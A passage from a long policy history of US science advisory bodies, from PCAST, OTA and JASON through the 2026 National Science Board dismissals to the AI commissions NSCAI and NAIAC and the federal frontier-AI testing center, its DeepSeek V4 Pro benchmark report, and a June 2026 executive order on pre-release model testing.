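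The visible support began with the first meeting, which George H. W. Bush held at Camp David. A White House photographer took pictures of members shaking hands with the president and vice president. Later presidents announced their science advisers and council members at televised events. Press attention usually faded afterward, and some members participated less. The two chairmen of George W. Bush's council wrote that about a quarter of its 35 members became inactive.

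PCAST can also show its recommendations to officials before it issues them. George H. W. Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, sent drafts to cabinet members for comment, much as PSAC had sent its antisubmarine report to the Navy. Officials could use this review to soften criticism before anyone outside the government reads it.

Most of PCAST's work has concerned research funding, universities, manufacturing and science education. PSAC worked on those subjects and also told presidents that particular weapons would not work. PCAST has studied security at times, and some of its members have had clearances, but it has rarely had to judge a program that a powerful agency was pressing the president to approve.

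The study is better evidence of how PCAST works than of how much it matters. It counts detailed, practical recommendations as a strong sign of a policy role, even if nobody acts on them, and counts private deliberation as another. All the interviewees were former members, who had the same reason as PSAC's veterans to think well of their work. The study acknowledges that more research is needed to trace recommendations into budgets, executive orders and laws.

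### An office that worked for Congress

The second law of October 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress designed it so that neither party could control it. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, chose the director and approved the studies. In its final years, OTA had fewer than 200 employees and a budget of about $22 million a year. Its staff consulted outside panels that included people with opposing interests, and its reports usually compared several policies without recommending one.

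OTA could contradict a president in public, which PSAC's members could do only at some risk. In 1984 it published a paper on space-based missile defense by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense. Carter concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defense was too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had outside experts review it and then stood by it. The officials whose program Carter had criticized had no power over OTA's budget or staff.

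Congress could close OTA as easily as a president could close PSAC. Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising a smaller government, and they wanted to cut Congress's own budget first. Some of them thought OTA leaned toward the Democrats. Others complained that its reports, which often took a year or two, arrived after the vote. Its main users had been committee chairmen, and House Democrats had just lost those posts after holding them for decades. OTA closed at the end of September 1995.

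Congress never repealed the law, so the office still legally exists. A future Congress could revive it by funding it, and several members have tried to do so. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has had a larger science and technology team that does some of the same work.

### JASON, advice by contract

JASON, the group of academics whose report on the bombing of North Vietnam failed to persuade Lyndon Johnson, started in 1960 and has outlived both PSAC and OTA. Its members, mostly university scientists with security clearances, spend several weeks together each summer on questions that government agencies pay them to study. A nonprofit company, MITRE, manages the contracts. JASON chooses its new members itself. Because it works as a contractor, it does not have to follow FACA's rules on balance and open meetings.

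This arrangement makes JASON's members unusually independent of any one official, but they need an agency to pay for each study. They can suggest topics, whereas PSAC could take up a question because its members thought the president ought to worry about it.

JASON's contract with the Pentagon has twice come close to ending. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, its main sponsor, wanted it to accept members the agency had picked. JASON refused, the agency stopped sponsoring it, and another Pentagon office took over the contract within months.

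The second time was in March 2019, when the Pentagon's research office told MITRE to wind up the work by the end of April. The Pentagon called this the economical choice. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, which relied on JASON's technical reviews, offered a temporary contract that kept the group together. In December Congress told the secretary of defense to seek continuing advice from JASON through the department's acquisition office. JASON has since also advised the National Science Foundation on how to protect university research from foreign interference. In 2024 *Public advocates, private advisors* still listed it as one of only five expert bodies that make recommendations about American research as a whole.

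The same list includes PCAST and the National Science Board, which was about to face a harder test than any of them.

### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration began closing advisory committees in 2025. Counts of the closures differ because they use different criteria. An analysis by the journal *Nature* found that the government had dissolved or merged more than 100 science committees, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 150 terminated at science agencies in 2025 alone. According to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, the White House called the committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective."

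FACA itself gave the administration some support for this. Congress wanted the law to bring about fewer committees as well as more open ones, and it told officials to close those that had outlived their purpose. Some consolidation may have been sensible. NASA, for example, says it merged several committees into one. But the government also ended a 14-member committee on long COVID that had never met, so nobody could have judged its advice ineffective. It ended another that had been working on hospital guidance for a drug-resistant fungus.

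Other committees had been useful because they could advise against an agency's plans. Juan Meza, a mathematician, told NPR that a committee he served on years ago had advised the Energy Department against an investment in supercomputers. The department's leaders did not like the advice, but they took it.

Most of these committees had little legal protection, but the National Science Board had more. Congress created it in 1950, in the same law that created the National Science Foundation (NSF), and gave it some power over the foundation. The board sets policy for NSF, approves its largest awards, and has a legal duty to approve its budget, as Scientific American notes. It also advises Congress and the president. It normally has 24 part-time members, whom the president appoints to staggered six-year terms, plus the NSF director.

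On April 24, 2026, the Presidential Personnel Office emailed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board to end their appointments immediately. One member said they had been finishing a report on the state of American science (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*).

The board had already lost some of its influence. Several members said the White House budget office had told NSF's leaders not to share spending plans with them. Victor McCrary, the board's chairman, said NSF's leaders were under instructions not to show the plans to anyone else, "including the board," according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). The board therefore could not see how NSF planned to spend its money, even though its legal duties include approving a budget.

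### The legal dispute over the National Science Board

The White House did not announce the dismissals and at first did not explain them. A spokesperson later cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about patent judges who had been making final decisions that nobody above them could change. The Constitution lets Congress exempt some officials, called inferior officers, from Senate confirmation, but the court ruled that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review their decisions. In the White House's view, the Science Board's powers raised the same problem, because its members had not needed Senate confirmation since 2012, when a law removing the requirement took effect.

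The concern had some basis. A board that approves an agency's budget has more than advisory power, and the board's own members had taken the ruling seriously. Julia Phillips, one of those dismissed, said the board had started describing its positions as recommendations instead of approvals (Taylor 2026, *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows*).

But the ruling does not explain why every member was dismissed. The Supreme Court left the patent judges in office and let the Senate-confirmed head of the patent office review their decisions. Congress could give the NSF director a similar power over the board's decisions. Dismissing the members does not solve the constitutional problem, because under the present law any replacements would also take office without Senate confirmation. The White House said it wanted to work with Congress to update the statute, but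 did not say how.

In a letter of May 12, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) called the dismissals "legally dubious" and argued that *Arthrex* did not necessarily apply, because the board is not an administrative court. They conceded that the statute sets no criteria for removing a member, but said Congress had clearly meant the board to have some independence.

These two arguments are hard to combine. Courts have generally read a fixed term as the longest someone may serve, not as protection against earlier removal. The best-known exception is from 1958, when the Supreme Court ruled that Eisenhower could not remove a member of a war claims commission at will, although the law said nothing about removal. Its reason was that the commission decided cases much as a court does. If the Science Board is nothing like a court, *Arthrex* is a weak reason to dismiss its members, but the 1958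 decision is also little help to them in regaining their seats.

The Democrats demanded immediate reinstatement, and more than 30 Nobel laureates signed an open letter asking Congress to oppose the move. Neither had any visible effect. The seats were still empty in September (Widder, 2026, *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*). Trump could fill them at any time, and the new members would have no better protection than the old ones.

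### Statutes, contracts and Congress as protection

A statute preserved the National Science Board but did not prevent the removal of all its members. Congress could have tried to protect them by requiring a good reason for removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* counts 33 federal boards and commissions with full-time, Senate-confirmed members, and the laws for 16 of them contain such a requirement. This protection may be less reliable than it once was. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two officials out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the law allowed their removal only for specified reasons.

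Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, blames the 2012 law and thinks the scientific community accepted it without understanding its drawbacks. This is partly right. Senate confirmation would have taken away the White House's *Arthrex* argument and given senators a say over replacements. But it would not by itself have stopped the dismissals, since presidents often remove Senate-confirmed officials.

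The vacant NSF directorship shows that senators can hold up a nominee they are unsure of but cannot make the president choose a better one. The last director resigned in April 2025, and Trump's nominee, Jim O'Neill, would be the first director who is neither a scientist nor an engineer. A Senate committee was due to vote on his nomination on November 18, 2026. *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (SEJ, 2026) reported that the vote was off by that morning because the Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, doubted that O'Neill had done enough to stand up for science. *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the foundation's acting director plans to leave by the end of the year.

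Under JASON's contract, the Pentagon could stop paying the group but could not choose or dismiss its members. The group survived in 2019 because another agency valued its work. This arrangement is a useful safeguard for scientists whom several agencies can hire. It would protect a committee much less if the president were its only possible client, or if the White House told every agency to stop paying.

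Working for Congress protected OTA from the executive branch for more than 20 years, until the majority in Congress changed. Congress's control of spending has been a steadier protection. In January 2026 Congress rejected the White House's proposal to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent and kept the budget at $8.75 billion. Three months later the White House dismissed NSF's board anyway, and it has proposed $3.96 billion for the next budget year. Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027. They could amend the board's statute to protect its members from removal, but Trump would have to sign the bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

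## The first US advisory bodies for AI, 2018 to 2025

Congress created two national advisory bodies on AI within three years, with nearly opposite designs. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, "the commission" below) had a full-time staff, access to classified information and a fixed closing date. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) has no closing date, but its members are unpaid and it has the equivalent of two full-time employees.

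### A temporary commission with its own staff

The annual defense act of August 2018 set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study how the United States could develop AI for its security and defense. The secretaries of defense and commerce, together with the senior Republican and Democrat on each of six congressional committees, chose its 15 members. They were appointed for the life of the commission, so a new president could not replace them as their terms expired. Congress first scheduled the commission to end in October 2020, then extended it by a year.

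Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Four other members held senior jobs at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Others came from universities, research institutes and In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves the intelligence agencies.

In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks a "dedicated full-time staff" and the agencies that lent the commission civilian and military personnel. He also mentions many briefings, some classified. These working conditions were much closer to PSAC's than to PCAST's.

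The commission also issued recommendations every quarter because, as NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains, waiting a year for the final report would have meant missing that year's budget and defense bill. It later supplied draft laws and executive orders that officials could copy. The Office of Technology Assessment had lost support in Congress partly because its reports arrived after Congress had voted.

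The final report, of March 2021, was more than 700 pages long. According to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, its main message was that the military should start using AI quickly or risk losing the next big war. The commission wanted federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and it proposed a government academy for digital specialists. It also wanted the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to assess the risks of their AI systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). It did not support a ban on autonomous weapons. In its 2020 interim report, NSCAI had called for a technology council led by the White House and a technology adviser, similar to what Rabi and Killian asked Eisenhower for in 1957.

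### How many recommendations Congress enacted

The available counts come from the commission and people who worked for it. Tara Rigler, its former spokesperson, said that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the defense act for 2021, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). NSCAI's *Final Report* mentions only "a number of" them. In September 2021 the commission wrote on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills--some already law." This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because most bills never pass.

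Schmidt later said that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion." He also said that a similar team working on "the secret stuff" had a comparable effect, a claim outsiders cannot check.

Even 19 recommendations in one law is a good result for an advisory body. But the examples Rigler gave were fairly modest, such as testing recruits' computational thinking and training personnel departments to find people with AI skills. The most expensive proposal was less successful. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) put federal spending on AI research at about $6 billion in 2021, and the Biden administration asked for $1.7 billion for civilian AI research the following year.

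The foreign policy scholar Jordan Tama studied 51 commissions on national security and found that the most successful were those the executive branch had created in response to a crisis. On average, the government carried out about half of their recommendations, according to FDD (2025), a foreign policy think tank. The NSCAI succeeded even though Congress created it and no single event like Sputnik had prompted it. Part of its success probably came from persistence. After the final report, it planned to spend six months working with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to get its proposals adopted, and its executive director said it would concentrate on the next defense act (Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*). PSAC's members had no such role in Congress, because they worked for the president.

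### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt was investing in AI companies while he led the commission. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised this in a December 2022 letter to the secretary of defense, which drew on reports by the news outlets CNBC and Protocol. Warren (2022) wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into companies focused on AI, and that this gave him a "clear conflict of interest" in recommending more federal spending on AI.

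Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for up to $950 million in contracts on a battle management system. Another of its investments, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's advanced research agency while Schmidt was still chairman. He also invested his own money in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI. He disclosed the Beacon investment to the government, but the public learned of it only later.

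The government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's ethics disclosure form when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, asked for the commission's records. Readers of his report therefore could not check his holdings, although the government could. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, later reported that he had asked the commission to help him find people to meet privately in China.

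None of this shows that Schmidt broke the law. The conflict-of-interest law of 1962 forbids advisers from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their finances. A contract for Rebellion Defense would count, but a proposal to raise national spending on AI research probably would not. PSAC's members had benefited from the same gap in the law when they recommended more money for university science. But they stood to gain mostly through their employers and their fields, while Schmidt owned stakes in the companies.

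The 14 other members' agreement to the report is a weak defense of Schmidt, because several of them worked for companies that sell computing services to the government. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and the military, told Tech Policy Press that she did not accept that the commission was independent. A stronger defense is that nearly everyone who had built large AI systems in 2018 had money in the industry, but that is a reason to hear from such people, not to make one of them chairman. PSAC had Teller to challenge it on weapons, whereas nobody on the commission had an obvious interest in arguing that $32 billion was too much.

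### The rulings on open records and open meetings

The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020. According to EPIC, it did not announce these meetings in the Federal Register or open them to the public. EPIC requested the commission's records, got none, and sued in September 2019.

In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Freedom of Information Act covered the commission. The case drew on *Soucie v. David*, the 1971 lawsuit over Garwin's report on the supersonic transport, in which the court asked whether the White House science office had "substantial independent authority." In 1974 Congress widened the definition of an agency to include any "establishment in the executive branch." McFadden found that the commission was such an establishment, so he did not need the older test, which now matters mainly for offices inside the White House.

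The second ruling, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), held that the commission was also subject to FACA, the open-meeting law. The government argued that the same body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. Judge McFadden saw no contradiction, since the Freedom of Information Act would require the commission to release existing documents on request, while FACA would require it to announce meetings and publish its papers as it worked.

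The government also argued that the commissioners were technically federal employees, and that FACA exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden answered that the commissioners had other jobs, met every other month and belonged to a temporary body, so they were neither permanent nor part-time under the law. Under the government's reading, an agency could avoid FACA by putting outside experts on the payroll for a short time.

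After the ruling, the commission streamed its full meetings online. By its final report, it had held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages of records and posted about 700 pages of drafts for comment. Classified material stayed closed to the public. The two sides settled the rest of the case in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021)).

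The commission does not seem to have lost influence by working in the open. The defense act with the 19 recommendations became law seven months after the FACA ruling. But the commission had worked out its general approach in private during its first year, and its working groups did much of the detailed work. Its experience therefore supports publishing drafts and recommendations more than it supports making experts hold every discussion in public.

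### A permanent committee inside the Commerce Department

The same defense act created NAIAC. The secretary of commerce, not the president, appoints its members after considering recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientific bodies and others. The law lists 13 subjects for the committee, including workers, civil rights, regional opportunity, research funding and "progress toward artificial general intelligence" (U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*).

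Congress wanted a first report by January 1, 2022, but the committee had no members by then. The Commerce Department named the first 27 in April 2022, and they met on May 4. Thirteen of them worked for companies or a software trade association, and seven were professors. Most of the rest came from nonprofits, including one from a labor federation's technology institute. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It also lists Yll Bajraktari, who had run the NSCAI's staff and by then ran a private successor that Schmidt funded.

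NAIAC's charter, which FACA requires, keeps the committee at a distance from the president. Its required reports reach the president through the secretary of commerce, who can also remove any member at will. NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, provides staff time equal to two full-time employees and about $750,000 a year, a small fraction of PSAC's budget. A NIST employee must approve every meeting and agenda. The charter does not provide for access to classified information (U.S. Department of Commerce, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, 2024).

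The charter's conflict-of-interest rules depend on whom a member speaks for. Members the department appoints for their own expertise must file confidential financial disclosures. Others can serve as representatives of a particular interest, such as an industry. This is more honest than presenting an industry representative as neutral, but it makes the committee more like a negotiation among interests than a panel of independent experts.

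### What NAIAC recommended

NAIAC worked quickly once it had members. It held 22 numbered meetings between May 2022 and September 2024, mostly online in its later years. By May 2024 it had issued 18 sets of recommendations and heard from more than 70 outside experts. Its May 2023 Year 1 report proposed 14 objectives and 24 actions to the White House.

PSAC's panel on the nuclear bomber had one question to answer, while NAIAC's papers covered many subjects, including AI literacy, government purchasing, help for former prisoners and the needs of developing countries. A separate subcommittee on law enforcement, which Congress had also required, pressed for police and other agencies to publish more about the AI they use.

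NAIAC published findings on the potential future risks of AI in October 2023 and a further paper with recommendations in 2024. It also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents and issued a statement on the danger AI could pose to humanity's survival. NAIAC later said the statement's main point was that concern about this danger should not distract from existing risks and opportunities. Members with very different views could sign such a statement, but it gave the president little help in deciding how seriously to take the danger.

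Three of the six members of NAIAC's working group on preparing for future AI worked for Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee*. These three probably knew more about the next generation of models than anyone else on the committee. But much of what they knew belonged to their employers, and NAIAC had no power to make the companies share it.

On January 28, 2025, eight days after Donald Trump returned to office, NAIAC voted for a draft list of priorities in ten areas. The priorities included a national campaign to teach people about AI, help for workers it displaces and a task force for small businesses. The committee also asked the administration to fully staff the National AI Initiative Office and to give the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing center at NIST, legal authorization and more money (Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft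 Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025)).

### Whether anything followed

NAIAC has claimed a good deal of influence on President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Three of its recommendations show how hard such claims are to judge.

The best case for NAIAC's influence is the requirement that each major agency name a chief AI officer. The order came five months after NAIAC's Year 1 report, and the committee lists the requirement among its recommendations that the order put into practice. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that April his budget office told agencies to keep or appoint such officers. The evidence that the idea came from NAIAC is the committee's own account, and other people had proposed similar posts.

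NAIAC also lists the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers access to computing power and data. Its claim here is weaker, because the law that created NAIAC had also ordered a 12-member task force to plan the resource, and that work was already under way before NAIAC first met. At most, the committee helped persuade the administration to go ahead with it.

NAIAC's influence on the AI Safety Institute is harder to judge. In December 2023, after the government had announced the institute, NAIAC published advice on how to set it up, and in January 2025 it asked for more support for the institute. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it, and by March 2026 it had agreements with three frontier AI companies, according to NIST (2026). This is roughly what NAIAC wanted, but the institute's usefulness to national security agencies is enough to explain its survival,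 and nothing in NIST's account connects that survival to NAIAC.

### NAIAC's status in late 2026

NAIAC still formally exists. Its current charter, filed on September 13, 2024, lasts four years, and Congress exempted the committee from the rule that would have closed it after two. NIST's official web page for the committee, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, was last updated on July 22, 2026. It lists no scheduled meetings and gives an email address for anyone who wants the members' names.

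The terms of all NAIAC's original members had ended by April 2025. Only four people on the last full list, from late 2024, had terms ending later, in September 2027. If the department has appointed nobody since, NAIAC has at most four members, though its charter requires at least nine. The listed terms on the law enforcement subcommittee ended in March 2026. It is unclear from NIST's public page whether the department has filled any of these seats.

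Small signs suggest that the administration has not given up on the committee. NIST still invites nominations, and its page now mentions that members may be asked about subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan. But the charter calls for at least two meetings a year, and the page shows none since the vote in January 2025.

### Design or demand?

| Feature | PSAC under Eisenhower | NSCAI | NAIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
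| Trust of the leader | Its chairman saw the president regularly | Worked closely with Congress | Sends its reports through the secretary of commerce |
| Classified access | Yes | Yes | None in its charter |
| Technical expertise | Leading scientists, with panels of specialists | Technology executives and researchers, with a full-time staff | A broad mix of members, with little staff |
| Conflicts of interest | Ties to universities and military contractors | Ties to technology companies, and the chairman's own investments | Members from AI companies |
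| Publication | Mostly confidential | Mostly public after the 2020 ruling, except for secrets | Public |
| Protection from dismissal | None for the committee | Members appointed for the commission's whole life | A law protects the committee but not its members |

NAIAC's design explains some of its weakness. Its two employees could not support serious studies of 13 subjects, and without access to classified information it could not advise on the military uses of AI in any depth. A president who wanted a quick opinion was also unlikely to ask a group that normally had to announce its meetings in advance. The NSCAI had none of these handicaps in its first year, and it accomplished more.

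But design can't be the whole explanation, because the charter allows the president to request a meeting at any time. NAIAC had the same legal structure under both Biden and Trump. It met often under Biden, and the White House adopted policies that matched its advice, even if the advice was not the cause. After Trump took office, the Commerce Department let nearly all the members' terms expire. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reported an early sign in the week of the vote, when the link to the members' biographies led only to the White House website.

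PSAC's predecessor had a similar problem under Truman, who hardly used it. Eisenhower began to consult it before he moved it into the White House, so in that case the president's interest came before the better design.

The NSCAI is consistent with this, because members of Congress also wanted its advice. They had chosen most of its commissioners and needed provisions for the defense bill they pass every year. Its staff and draft laws helped it meet that demand. With the NSCAI's staff and budget, NAIAC would have written better reports, but the Trump administration would still have had little reason to read them.

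## The US government's testing center for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

NAIAC could discuss frontier models, but its charter gave it no way to examine one. The US testing center runs experiments on these models, sometimes before the public can use them. It is a small unit of NIST, the agency that also provides NAIAC's staff. The center measures what models can do, and other officials decide how to respond.

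### Three names and no statute

The Biden administration set up the center as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's main point of contact in the government. The center went on testing models, although observers had expected it to drop safety and focus on helping the industry move faster.

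In the fall of 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

Officials could easily rename and redirect the center because Congress funds it but has not written its duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. In this respect, the center has no more protection than PSAC had.

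### What developers give the testers

The center gets access to American models through voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release, and in classified settings if necessary. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

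Developers often give the center a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A public chatbot will usually refuse to help someone break into a computer network, but the refusal does not show whether the chatbot could have helped. Someone may later find a way around the safeguards, so testers want to know what the model can do without them. They can then test the safeguards separately.

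The results go first to the developer, who may fix the problems, and to other parts of the government. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Those agencies include the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department's laboratories and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The public learns only what the center or the developer chooses to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency.

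No law requires a developer to submit a model for testing or to act on the results. OpenAI has nevertheless asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This suggests that the company finds the tests useful, though it may also like that the center has no power over it.

### Budget and staff

Congress gives the center $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Adjusted for inflation, that is slightly less than PSAC spent. PSAC needed money mainly for staff, panels and travel, while the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for the experiments. The center must pay for its own experiments, and it competes for staff with some of the richest companies.

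Transformer puts the center's funding this year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reports that the British AI Security Institute has almost six times as much, while the Associated Press puts the center's regular budget at about one-eighth of the institute's. The two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The center also has less than a third of the institute's staff. Its people nevertheless have a good reputation, and they include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

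### How the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, shows what the center can do with this staff. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The center ran it on rented chips and did not need the company's permission.

CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks (standardized sets of tasks) in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made American models look best. It kept time and computing effort comparable by limiting how much text each model could process on the longer tasks. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it had set up V4 Pro properly.

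| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in existing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
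| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Overall score | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

The other two benchmarks also tested competition mathematics, and all three models scored between 94 and 99 percent on them.

The overall score comes from a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 percent when its ability equals the difficulty. The center found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then rescaled them so that every 200 points tripled a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as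 high. On a task V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The center concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. The two estimates differed largely because the center used benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions were not public. A model can do well on a public test partly because the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data.

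The report also compared costs. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. A government that worries about companies adopting Chinese models needs to know how the models compare on cost as well as capability.

The eight-month figure depends on the center's decision to give each of the five areas equal weight. V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 in science and slightly ahead in mathematics, so its low overall score came mainly from hacking, programming and abstract puzzles. Giving most of the weight to scientific uses would have made the gap much smaller. The center also estimated V4 Pro's score in hacking, the ability that worries security officials most, from only part of the hacking benchmark.

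Readers could see these weaknesses because the center published its method. Bethe's 1958 report on monitoring a test ban was secret, so few people could check it for weaknesses.

### A director removed within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but replaced him with Chris Fall within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it decided against appointing Burns while he was still completing his paperwork. Other accounts say he had been in the job for four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for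 "any lawful purpose."

One reasonable argument against having someone from a developer run the center is that he would have to judge the work of former colleagues and their competitors. But the department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, and a rule against hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who understand these models, the same problem PSAC had with weapons scientists.

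### The executive order of June 2

That spring, Anthropic's model Mythos had made hacking an urgent subject in Washington. At first the company gave it only to a limited group of organizations so they could look for weaknesses in software. The government was poorly prepared. According to IFP, a think tank, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure such as power and water systems still didn't have access to Mythos weeks later.

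On June 2, Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
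2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defenses before attackers get it.

The order explicitly does not authorize a license or any other required permission to release a model. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

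The order does not mention the center. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the system, and they must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The May draft's list did not include the Commerce Department. The order does not specifically require the NSA's director to consult it when he decides which models are covered.

The NSA has good reasons to be involved, since it knows how foreign governments attack computer networks and can compare a model's abilities with secret information about real attacks. But the center already had agreements with developers and experience testing their models. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

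### The halt to publication

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. The center could continue its tests and share the results inside the government. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identifies Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

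The Journal connected the decision to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help an attacker choose a model or a method. Published test questions also lose their value when developers train models on them. These are reasons to withhold some details, but the DeepSeek report shows that the center could publish scores and methods without revealing its private questions.

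Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the center publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that by publishing its reports, the center helps American researchers and warns businesses about security problems in Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in such models, although it was supposed to study both under Trump's own AI plan. Khanna (2026) also asked why the department had removed information about its testing agreements from its website. The center may have dropped the subject of propaganda before the June instruction, since the May report on V4 Pro covered only capabilities and costs.

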